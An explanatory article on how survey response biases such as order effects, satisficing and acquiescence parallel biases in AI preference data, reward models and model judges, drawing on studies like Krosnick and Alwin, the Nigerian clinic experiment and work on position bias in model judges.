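# Survey response biases and their counterparts in AI preference data

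## How satisfaction surveys and AI preference data record approval

A response bias is a systematic shift in people's answers that comes from something other than the quality being measured. Survey methodologists have documented such biases for decades. Respondents agree too readily with statements, favour options because of their place in a list, let one strong impression affect every rating, or choose mostly ratings near the top of the scale. Hospitals and companies encounter these biases in their satisfaction questionnaires. AI developers now encounter them too, because they train and evaluate language models on similar judgements, called preference data. A rater, who may be a paid labeller, an ordinary user or another model, records which of an AI system's responses is better, or how good each one is.

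Patients who have just left an American hospital may receive HCAHPS's *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024), a questionnaire sponsored by the US Department of Health and Human Services. One question is "During this hospital stay, how often did nurses listen carefully to you?", and patients choose never, sometimes, usually or always. Near the end, they also rate the hospital from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). The instructions tell patients to leave any other hospital stay out of their answers, so each answer records one person's judgment of one stay on a fixed scale.

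*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an early screen that labellers used at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The labeller chats with the model, receives two candidate replies and marks a preference on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale has no midpoint, so the labeller cannot declare a tie. Anthropic then kept only the direction of the preference for training, not its strength. Lambert points out that the preferred reply need not be correct, since both may be wrong. Unlike an "always" on the hospital form, which has meaning on its own, a preference for A doesn't show whether A is any good.

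### How a person arrives at an answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided answering an attitude question into four stages. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, a position paper that brings survey research to AI developers, call them comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. The patient works out what "listen carefully" covers, recalls moments with the nurses, combines those memories into a judgement, and fits the judgement to one of four boxes. People can go back a step, for instance when the boxes change how they read the question. The labeller goes through similar stages, deciding what "better" means here, reading the two replies and recalling what they know about the topic, weighing accuracy against tone, and choosing a point on the scale.

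Each step in answering a survey question can go wrong. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. Support was 27.5% when the question came immediately after a block of questions about inflation, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. The inflation questions had apparently led respondents to take the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect vanished once the wording made the issue clear, which suggests that the error occurred at the comprehension step.

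Tourangeau and Rasinski treat retrieval as a kind of sampling that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily, so a patient may answer from the last night on the ward and forget the first four nights. At the mapping step, people also adjust their answers to match what they said earlier or what sounds respectable. Someone with a stable attitude can therefore still give unstable answers, because they put the answer together afresh each time.

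Answering carefully takes effort, so people often satisfice, which means they give an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A respondent may hurry through retrieval and integration, or skip both and choose an answer based on a surface cue. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies showing that people do not read every option in a "select all that apply" list, and they report that respondents take more shortcuts as questionnaires get longer. Some respondents learn to answer "no" once they notice that "yes" brings follow-up questions. A labeller who compares long replies for hours has at least as much reason to satisfice.

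### From labels to a trained system

The best-known use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses to predict which ones raters would choose. Finally, the language model responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. Human raters see almost none of the responses in this last step, and the reward model's scores reflect any habits it learned from their earlier choices.

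The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Give response A a score a and response B a score b. The probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, since only the difference counts. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and they adjust the model to reduce the average loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a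 choice of B leads to a larger correction.

Developers can also do without a separate scoring model and prompt an ordinary language model, called a model judge, to compare responses in place of a person. The judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's question and both replies, much as a labeller would see them. Lambert prints the prompt for MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat ability, which includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The prompt also includes warnings against position biases and favouring certain names. These warnings show which biases the designers expected, but whether they work has to be tested.

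Model judges were first used for evaluation and then for training, because they produce preference data far more cheaply than people do. People outside the laboratories can't easily tell how far model judges have replaced human raters. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-made preference data about as useful as human data, while the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Reward models and model judges both stand in for human raters, and the term "preference model" covers both.

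### Random error and bias

Many people change their answers when they are asked the same political question in a series of interviews. Zaller and Feldman (1992) propose that this happens because most people answer from whatever comes to mind at that moment. If what comes to mind varies haphazardly, the error is random. It raises some answers and lowers others, so it largely cancels out when a satisfaction survey averages the answers of a thousand patients.

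Random error does slightly more harm than that in paired comparisons, but the harm is limited. If labellers press the wrong button one time in ten when judging the earlier pair, which has a true difference of 1, A wins about 68 comparisons in 100 instead of 73. A reward model fitted to those choices would estimate the difference as 0.78. A still ranks ahead, and more labels make that ordering more certain.

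Collecting more labels does not correct bias. Suppose raters unconsciously add a full point to whichever response is longer, and the shorter response deserves to lead by half a point. The longer one then leads by half a point and wins 62% of comparisons, and ten times as many labels would only measure that wrong result more precisely.

A patient who rates every hospital generously raises the average on a 0-to-10 scale, but a labeller's equal generosity to both responses cancels out in a paired comparison. The comparison does not remove a bias for or against a feature on which the responses differ, such as length, tone or place on the screen.

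There is evidence that errors in real data lean in one direction. Findings in the General Social Survey methods report *Satisficing* suggest that low-effort answering can badly distort correlations between questions. For example, if hurried respondents tick the same column all the way down a grid, unrelated items will appear to be correlated. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistencies also leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise alone should not cause changes that large. However, the flips do not show which verdicts were right, because inconsistent raters may also sincerely hold different views, which are lost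 when those raters are removed.

### Where labelling departs from a survey

Lessons from surveys do not automatically apply to labelling. Eckman and colleagues list several differences. A survey contains many different questions and then ends, while a labeller can judge nearly identical items for as long as they like, so their judgements can drift over a session. Survey respondents mostly report on themselves, while labellers mostly judge an object, such as a photograph or a tweet. Preference data falls between the two, because "which reply is more helpful?" calls for an opinion about an object, and opinions are especially sensitive to context.

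Survey researchers want to estimate something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while AI developers want a model that predicts labels for items nobody has labelled yet. Bias therefore affects their work differently. If patients overrate their hospitals by the same amount every year, the survey still shows the trend from year to year. A reward model that has learned to score longer responses higher will apply that bias to every new response it scores.

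Preference labelling also rests on less design research than satisfaction surveys do. According to HCAHPS (2025), two federal agencies developed the hospital questionnaire through cognitive interviews (in which researchers probe how people understand each question), focus groups, a large pilot and several field tests. Lambert calls the design of preference-labelling screens more an art than a science, and notes that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the screen affect what people do. Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether plainer wording in labelling instructions improves the labels.

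Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran one of the few experiments that measure how the layout of the labelling screen affects the trained model. They recruited 917 labellers in the United States to mark tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, gave them all the same definitions, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. In each layout, three labellers marked each of the same 3,000 tweets. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small pre-trained language model, separately on the labels from each layout and tested it on 750 held-out tweets with labels pooled from all five. The last two columns below show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's success rates on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

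| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
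| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Moving from one screen to two raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by about seven percentage points, though the tweets and the definitions stayed the same. Satisficing would explain this, since the hate-speech button came first in the list and labellers may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both categories together may also have made labellers pay more attention to the distinction between them. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations and regretted leaving out a version with the buttons in reverse order.

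The layout affected the models, but the results were mixed. Eckman and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where splitting the question improves the training data. The table supports this for offensive language. For hate speech, one of the two-screen layouts did worse than the single screen, and on a separate measure, the single-screen models were slightly better at ranking hateful tweets above the rest. Kern and colleagues declared no layout clearly superior. Accuracy could not have shown which labels were right anyway, because the test labels came from the same five layouts and there is no independent truth to check them against.

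Comparing the models' predictions is more informative. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On offensive language, the majority labels from the single screen agreed with those from the other layouts at 0.63 to 0.66, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74. The gap was wider between the models trained on those labels, at 0.68 to 0.75 against 0.86 to 0.90, so the single screen's effect on the labels had carried over to the model. Hate speech showed no such clear division, so not every peculiarity of a labelling task should be expected to show up this visibly.

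### Inherited, amplified, parallel and new biases

In the course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list acquiescence (agreeing regardless of content), social desirability and a preference for the first option as biases that language models share with humans. This resemblance does not show that a preference model learned such biases from people. The cause affects the remedy, because better labelling screens can only fix biases that come from the labels.

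An inherited bias is one that a model learned from the same bias in human text or human labels. Ideally, researchers would identify one by finding the bias in the people who supplied the data, then showing that changing only the data changes the model. The Kern experiment has this structure. The test is much harder for a bias that comes from the vast body of text a language model is trained on before anyone collects preferences, because few researchers can afford to retrain a model on altered text. A partial substitute is to measure the bias before and after preference training. If it appears only afterwards, the preference stage is the likely source.

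An amplified bias is an inherited bias that is larger in the model than in the people it learned from. Showing amplification requires all the evidence needed to show inheritance, plus a measurement of people and model on the same items and in the same units. In the earlier example, raters chose the longer response 62% of the time. A reward model that reproduced their preference exactly would score the longer response half a point higher, and so would rank it first every time. The bias would grow from 62% to 100% when measured in choices, but would not grow when measured in score differences. Both measures are legitimate, but anyone claiming amplification needs to specify which one they used.

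A parallel bias resembles a human one but has a different cause. A tired respondent may pick the first acceptable option to avoid reading the rest. A model judge does not get tired, so if it also favours the first response, the cause is probably something else. It would be evidence of a parallel bias if the model's bias persisted when the training labels were free of it, or if shorter tasks and more motivation reduced the bias in people but nothing comparable affected the model.

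A bias is new if it has no known counterpart in survey research. This is the most provisional of the classes because it rests on a search that found no counterpart, and a single overlooked study could move a bias out of it. Each classification applies to a bias in a particular model, so biases with the same name can belong to different classes. A reward model might inherit a preference for longer responses from its labellers, while a model judge develops a similar preference in another way. The two preferences would then need separate tests and possibly separate remedies.

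## Order effects and position bias

Survey researchers use the term "order effect" for several kinds of effect. The order of the answer options can change which one a respondent picks, and the order of the questions can change how a respondent interprets a question. Answers can also drift over a long session as people tire or get used to the material. Position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in a comparison, is closest to the effect of option order, since a rater who compares two AI responses is choosing from a list of two.

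### Lists on cards and lists read aloud

*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) analysed a split-ballot experiment, in which different respondents receive different versions of the same question. Interviewers for the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, showed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds of respondents saw the list in its usual order, and the rest saw it in reverse.

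When good manners came first on the list, as it did on the usual card, 26.4% of people chose it. When it came last, 10.1% did. Honesty fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when it moved from third on the list to eleventh, and consideration for others rose from 24.9% to 39.5% when it moved from eleventh to third. Honesty was the most popular quality on both cards, but good manners dropped from fifth most popular on the usual card to eleventh on the other.

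Krosnick and Alwin had predicted this advantage for early items, called a primacy effect. People reading a list use the first items as the standard for judging the rest. They also think more about the first items, and mostly think of reasons to choose them. Someone who is satisficing may stop at the first acceptable answers and barely consider the end of the list.

A list that an interviewer reads aloud should have the opposite effect, called a recency effect, in which respondents choose the last option more often. Each new option interrupts the respondent's thinking about the one before. Interviewers usually pause longest after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory.

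The details of the card experiment mostly support the satisficing explanation. Among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, order significantly affected all six qualities at the two ends of the list. Among the others, it significantly affected only one, though group sizes account for part of that contrast. Order also made almost no difference when the same people then named the three least important qualities, perhaps because the list was by then shorter and familiar. The people who received the usual card were better educated, a flaw that Krosnick and Alwin argue probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

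The best evidence on spoken questions comes from Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007). *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls, each with two answer options. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last. Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%. The recency effect was larger when the question was hard to follow, when the options were full sentences, and when many other questions came before it.

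The other 79% of the Gallup experiments showed no significant effect in either direction. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) had already described many apparently inconsistent findings in the field. A rater comparing two AI responses chooses between two options, as in the telephone questions, but reads them, as on the card, so neither the 2-point effect nor the 17-point effect can be assumed to apply.

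### Earlier questions and long sessions

Earlier questions affect answers to later ones by changing what comes to mind, as the inflation questions did in Tourangeau and Rasinski's example of the Monetary Control Bill. Eckman and colleagues cite order effects even in factual reports about crimes, bullying and disabilities.

Question order can also affect the labels in tasks with more than one question. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), who asked labellers whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Labellers found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The share labelled as offensive language changed little, from 33.8% when that question came first to 35.4% when it came second. In Kern and colleagues' later experiment, asking about hate speech first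 raised its share by less than two percentage points, so the seven-point effect may not be typical.

Labels can drift over a session. Eckman and colleagues report that Beck and colleagues (2024) found that the later a tweet appeared, the less often labellers flagged it. The study's design could not show why. Labellers may have tired and answered "no" by default. A very hateful tweet may have made the milder ones after it look acceptable, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Practice may also have made labellers more accurate, which would make the later labels better.

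Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho's *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects* found a similar decline in a long survey that asked people to rate work tasks for importance and frequency. Average ratings were lower for tasks that came later. The survey randomised the order of its blocks, so the later tasks were not simply the less important ones. The decline appeared both among people who finished the survey and among those who gave up partway.

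*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that, in three crowdsourced datasets, the item a labeller had just seen also affected their next label or rating. Shuffling the items separately for each labeller ensures that no item always comes late or always follows the same neighbour, but each labeller's judgements still drift over a session. A model judge that receives every comparison in a fresh prompt carries nothing over from the previous one, so its judgements don't drift this way.

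### Left and right on the comparison screen

There is little evidence on whether people favour one side of the screen when they compare AI responses, and survey theory gives no firm prediction. Labellers probably read the left-hand reply first and may judge the other against it. But the right-hand reply is fresher in their memory when they decide, and they can look back at both.

Some human vote counts offer a rough check for position bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which develops a statistical correction for position bias in model judges, lists the human votes in its data. Some of these votes come from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Excluding ties, response A received 2,771 of the Arena votes and response B 2,659, so A won 51.0%.

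If the site assigned models to A and B at random, raters with no position bias should split evenly on average. The 95% interval for A's share is 49.7% to 52.4%, so its small lead could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues did not test for human position bias, and the total could be nearly even because some users favor the left response and others the right. Still, a large shared preference for one side would be hard to reconcile with these counts.

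The usual reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot directly learn labellers' habit of favouring the response on one side. If the labelling software assigns sides at random, the habit only adds random error. But if labellers favour the left and replies from a newer model always appear there, the reward model may learn to overrate whatever is distinctive about that model's style.

### The swap test

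Model judges that compare two responses in one prompt can have a position bias. To measure it, developers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count how often the verdict changes from one response to the other. Survey researchers can rarely do this with people, who would remember their first answer, so they show the two orders to different respondents.

Position bias has been reported since model judges came into wide use. Cai and colleagues trace the finding to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced the MT-Bench benchmark and listed position bias among the faults of its judges, and to Wang and colleagues' *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, which circulated the same year and showed that swapping two responses could change the verdict. Recent judges still have the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang,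 2026) reports that swapping changed 32.0% of verdicts from a small Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from MiniMax's models.

A flip rate is not a direct measure of position bias, because a judge with some randomness in its verdicts will flip on close comparisons anyway. Cai and colleagues separate the two by adding one term to the Bradley–Terry model. With scores a and b for responses A and B, and a first-place bonus c, the probabilities are:

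P(A preferred when first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c))

P(A preferred when second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − c))

A negative c means the judge favours the second response. Suppose A is better by 0.4 and the first-place bonus is 0.5. When A comes first, its advantage is 0.9 and it wins 71% of the time. When A comes second, B gets the bonus, so A's advantage falls to −0.1 and it wins 47.5% of the time. The table compares this judge with an unbiased one, assuming the two runs of the swap test are independent.

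| | No position bias | First-place bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins when first | 60% | 71% |
| Better response wins when second | 60% | 47.5% |
| Better response wins, average of both orders | 60% | 59% |
| Verdict flips when the order changes | 48% | 51% |
| Judge picks the first response both times | 24% | 37% |
| Judge picks the second response both times | 24% | 14% |

This judge's position bias barely changes how many of its verdicts flip when the two responses swap places. The bias shows in the direction of the flips, because the judge picks the first response in both orders far more often than it picks the second in both. Readers who see only the total number of flips can therefore mistake an erratic judge for a biased one.

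The judges in Yang and colleagues' audit ran at a setting that leaves little randomness, so their flips are better evidence of position bias. If a judge had no randomness and always chose the response with the higher total of quality plus position bonus, it would flip only on close comparisons, where the quality gap was smaller than the bonus. A more discerning judge would flip less often even with the same bonus, because it would register larger quality gaps between the responses.

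Cai and colleagues estimated the position bonus for 21 model judges from more than 410,000 judgements, with every comparison presented in both orders. The estimates varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first response while others favoured the second. One judge's bias is therefore a poor guide to another's, and pooling several judges will not reliably cancel the bias.

### What swapping repairs

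The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. In the example, a developer who always placed the better response second would see it win only 47.5% of comparisons and pick the wrong one. Averaging the two orders raises its win rate to 59%, so the developer would pick the right one. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their model, a response's average win rate is above 50% exactly when it has the higher score.

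The average understates how strongly the judge prefers the better response. In the example it is only a percentage point too low, but with a bonus of 2 the better response would win 92% of the time when shown first and 17% when shown second, for an average of 54% instead of the unbiased 60%. Two judges with the same underlying preference can therefore produce different win rates, even after averaging over both orders, if one has a stronger position bias.

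Averaging on the scale of the scores instead of percentages solves this problem. In the example, the two advantages are 0.9 and −0.1. Their average is 0.4, the true gap, and half the difference between them is 0.5, the bonus. With real data, a developer needs enough verdicts to estimate the two win rates, and a single pair is too few.

Some developers may prefer to keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the responses are swapped. In the example, the better response wins both times in 34% of tests and loses both times in 15%. Keeping only those tests cancels out the position bias, but it discards about half of the data and makes the preference look stronger, at 69% instead of 60%.

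Averaging win rates over both presentation orders also causes problems when developers rank several systems. Suppose A's Bradley–Terry score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so A's is 2 higher than C's. With a position bonus of 2, converting the averaged win rates back to scores gives gaps of 0.45 between A and B, 0.45 between B and C, and 1.05 between A and C. The first two add up to only 0.90, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three. Cai and colleagues concede that the best approximation may still be good, particularly when the bias is small. In practice, this affects the size of the gaps more than the ranking.

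Their method estimates the bonus for coming first together with the scores, so it does not need every pair in both orders. Suppose that A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. The quality gaps around this loop add up to zero, so if the three measured advantages add up to 1.5, that total is three equal bonuses of 0.5. A developer who only compares a new model with an old one, always with the new one first, has no such loop and cannot separate the new model's quality from the bonus.

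To test their method, Cai and colleagues took five judges that were especially sensitive to order and discarded 95% of the swapped comparisons. Methods that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while theirs remained stable. Their method assumes that each judge's bonus is the same in every comparison. In simulations where the bonus varied from pair to pair, the correlation between the method's rankings and the true order fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, which was still higher than the 0.89 from using the limited human data alone.

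Correcting for order cannot remove a preference for a feature of the response itself. A judge that favours long answers will favour them in both positions and so pass the swap test. Removing position bias also does not make a judge agree with people. In the Chatbot Arena data, the judges' shared ranking did not fit human preferences on non-English prompts, even though it had been corrected for position. It did fit once Cai and colleagues recalculated it using only the judgements on those prompts.

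### Letters as well as positions

Judge prompts often label the responses A and B. Swapping the responses then changes both the label and the position of each one, so if the judge switches its preference to the other response, either change may be the cause.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the letters labelling the answers considerably affect how language models respond to survey questions. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, repeated the questions with the answers in different orders, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. A model that responded only to content would choose A as often as B, on average, if every answer appeared equally often under each letter.

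A model without position bias would choose each letter equally often when the answers are in random order. All the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested deviated substantially from that, and the smaller ones often chose A almost regardless of the question. In one example, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past year. When A stands for "yes", the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When A stands for "no", it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. Rescaling each pair to add up to one and averaging over the two orders gives "yes" a probability of 0.52, although most Americans answer "no".

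Base models, which have learned from text but have not been trained to follow instructions, generally showed this pattern. When the researchers averaged over the orders, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly among the options on every question, so their apparent opinions had come mostly from the layout. The answers of models with instruction or preference training varied more from question to question, but were not reliably closer to those of the American population. Even for GPT-4, the closest match, only 6 of the 25 answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split.

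Here randomising the order removed the bias and showed that little else shaped the answers. Among the human respondents in the card experiment, however, honesty came top in both orders, and Krosnick and Alwin found the same underlying contrast between valuing obedience and valuing independence whichever card people had seen.

The census study is weaker evidence of how much letters affect a model judge. A model answering census questions has no household to report on, so a weak cue can settle its answer, whereas a judge compares two responses that usually differ in ways it can detect. The study's models also date from 2024 or earlier. As with the census questions, finding out whether a judge is following letters or positions requires varying the two separately, for example by sometimes labelling the first response B.

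### Why people and models favour a position

Limited effort explains much of the human pattern. Order effects are larger among people who find the task harder, on difficult questions, and towards the end of a long interview. They also reverse direction when respondents hear the options instead of reading them, which is expected if the effects depend on which option gets the most thought.

The models seem to prefer A partly because of the letter itself, and fatigue cannot explain their preference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it persisted when they moved the option labelled A to other places in the list, whereas a human primacy effect depends on an option's position. The preference was about as strong in base models as in models with instruction or preference training, so preference labels are an unlikely source. The models may have learned it from their pretraining text, but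 the study did not test that.

Position bias may also come from the design of language models. In most of them, an attention mechanism lets each word draw on earlier words but not later ones, so a model judging two responses can use the first when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Models also use position encoding to represent word order, and in many designs this makes the influence of one word on another depend on the distance between them. The two responses could therefore influence the verdict differently, because the second is closer to where it begins.

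These asymmetries make some position bias unsurprising, but they do not determine its direction. The range of estimates from Cai and colleagues suggests that judges with the same left-to-right design can favour opposite positions, so training must matter too. To attribute a particular judge's bias to attention or position encoding, researchers would have to alter that component and see whether the bias changed.

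Because the causes differ, different remedies make sense. For surveys, Krosnick and Alwin proposed shortening the list and telling respondents that a question needs extra concentration, because randomising the order only spreads the distortion evenly without correcting each person's answer. A model judge comparing two responses already has the shortest possible list, and researchers can measure its bias by asking the same question twice with the order reversed.

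## Acquiescence in surveys and leniency in model judges

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or answer "yes" regardless of its content. Researchers detect it by reversing the meaning of the question, whereas they detect position bias by swapping the order of two options. For example, a patient who agrees that a clinic is clean should disagree that it is dirty. If patients tend to agree with whichever statement they hear, some of them are responding to something other than the clinic's cleanliness.

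*Effects of acquiescent response set on patient satisfaction ratings* (Ware, 1978) summarised three surveys with 1,280 respondents in total. Between 40% and 60% of respondents showed some acquiescence, and 2% to 10% showed a lot. The bias was greatest among people with less education or income, which distorted comparisons between groups. In one example, favourably worded items exaggerated the difference in satisfaction between education groups, while unfavourably worded items did not detect it. This would be expected if the less educated patients really were somewhat more satisfied, because agreeing too readily raises their scores on favourable items and lowers them on unfavourable ones.

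### Politeness, low effort and deference

Some people agree because contradicting an interviewer feels rude. Others agree because it is easy, especially when "agree" is the first answer, which makes acquiescence a form of satisficing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, mentions a third explanation, a reluctance to contradict the assumed authority behind a questionnaire. Where few services exist, patients may also avoid criticism for fear of losing access to care, according to *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8*.

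Reversing the question detects only some of these motives. Someone who is hurried, or polite to the interviewer, will agree with either statement. But a patient who is afraid of offending the clinic will agree that it is clean and disagree that it is dirty, just as a satisfied patient would. Detecting that fear requires a change of setting. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* reports that satisfaction in Paraguay was 40% lower when interviewers waited a few days and asked patients at home. Fear of offending the clinic may explain some of that drop, but the delay may also have contributed.

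### The Nigerian clinic experiment

In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018) tested how wording affected the answers of more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria. Dunsch (2022) describes the design in more detail in *Randomized Controlled Trials in West Africa*. Interviewers arrived unannounced at 80 primary health centres in six states and questioned patients after their visits, away from the building. Each patient heard up to 11 statements, depending on which services they had used. Software on the interviewer's tablet randomly assigned each patient favourable statements ("This health facility is clean"), unfavourable ones ("This health facility is dirty") or a mixture. Patients could agree, disagree or do neither. Agreeing with a favourable statement or disagreeing with an unfavourable one counted as satisfaction.

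| Subject of the statement | Satisfied, favourable wording | Satisfied, unfavourable wording | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory fees | 88.6% | 69.7% | 18.9 |
| Medicine fees | 89.2% | 77.6% | 11.6 |
| Privacy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 11.1 |
| Time with staff | 96.5% | 85.6% | 10.9 |
| Trust in treatment decisions | 98.8% | 88.6% | 10.2 |
| Opening hours | 97.4% | 89.8% | 7.6 |
| Waiting time | 91.8% | 84.7% | 7.1 |
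| Cleanliness | 93.0% | 87.7% | 5.3 |
| Explanation of the condition | 97.4% | 93.4% | 4.0 |
| Courtesy and respect | 98.6% | 96.1% | 2.5 |
| Registration fees | 94.2% | 92.2% | 2.0 |
| All statements | 94.9% | 87.4% | 7.5 |

Ten of the 11 drops were statistically significant, all but the one for registration fees. The largest drop, for laboratory fees, is based on only 178 patients. Wording also changed the ranking of topics. Trust in treatment decisions ranked first with favourable wording and fifth with unfavourable wording, so a manager looking for the clinics' strengths would have reached different conclusions from the two questionnaires.

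Some of the paired statements are not exact opposites. A patient who finds a clinic neither clean nor dirty may disagree with both statements, which counts as dissatisfaction in one version and satisfaction in the other. That would raise satisfaction under the unfavourable wording, so it can't explain the drop and may have hidden part of it. The unfavourable version of the trust item also contains the word "not", which the researchers otherwise avoided, and some patients may have been confused by the double negative when they tried to disagree.

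Dunsch and colleagues conclude that high reported satisfaction probably overstates the quality of care. The size of the overstatement depends on how satisfied the acquiescent patients really are. Suppose that 7.5% of patients agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely. Favourable wording then counts all of the 7.5% as satisfied, and unfavourable wording counts none of them. To match the observed averages, 94.5% of the sincere patients must be satisfied. If the acquiescent patients are as satisfied as the rest, the favourable wording is nearly right and the unfavourable wording is about seven points too low. If none of them are satisfied, the true figure is 87.4%. The experiment shows that wording affects the results, but not which wording is more accurate.

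Unlike Ware, Dunsch reports that acquiescence was similar across patients of different gender, income and education. One estimate is consistent with Ware, with a drop 2.4 points larger among less educated patients, but a single such result among many comparisons could be chance.

The usual advice is to balance favourable and unfavourable statements, and Ware found that scores from balanced questionnaires had little or no correlation with acquiescence. However, someone who agrees with everything scores as half satisfied on a balanced questionnaire, whatever they think. In the example above, the balanced average is 91.2%, although 94.5% of the sincere patients are satisfied.

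Mixing the statements did not make the Nigerian patients' individual answers more reliable either. Favourable statements scored about the same in the mixed list as in the all-favourable list. Unfavourable statements scored 12.4 points below that level in the mixed list, but only 6.7 points below it in the all-unfavourable list. Patients may have become used to agreeing and missed the reversals. Only 16% of patients heard a mixed list, so the size of the extra drop is uncertain. Survey designers can avoid the problem by not using agree/disagree statements. The American hospital survey, for example, asks how often nurses listened carefully.

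### Do models lean towards "no"?

Language models learn from human text, so they might also agree too readily. Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 7,602 questions about legal texts, mostly in English or Polish and the rest in German. A neutral version of each question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked for a "yes" or "no", including one that asked whether the model agreed that the clause was valid and one that asked whether it disagreed. An earlier, much smaller test by Tjuatja and colleagues had found no consistent pattern.

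In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when asked whether they agreed with it than when asked to choose between the two options. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of the 3,394 neutral questions, but said "no" 1,977 times when asked whether it agreed with the first. People would be expected to shift towards "yes" instead. For four of the five models, Braun also counted more "no" answers to the disagreement questions than choices of the second option in the neutral version. He concluded that the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The wording also changed the answers in German and Polish, but in no clear direction.

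The result for the disagreement questions depends on which neutral figure they are compared with. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid endorses "valid", the first option. The matching neutral figure is therefore how often the model chose the first option, and every model said "no" less often than that. The table gives Braun's English counts as percentages. A model that responded only to content would have the same figure in the first three columns and 50% in the last.

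| Model | Chose first option, neutral | Said "yes", asked if it agrees | Said "no", asked if it disagrees | Said "yes", both wordings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 67.1% | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 79.7% | 41.7% | 21.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.0% | 75.3% | 47.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 38.0% | 7.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 41.8% | 43.5% | 49.1% |

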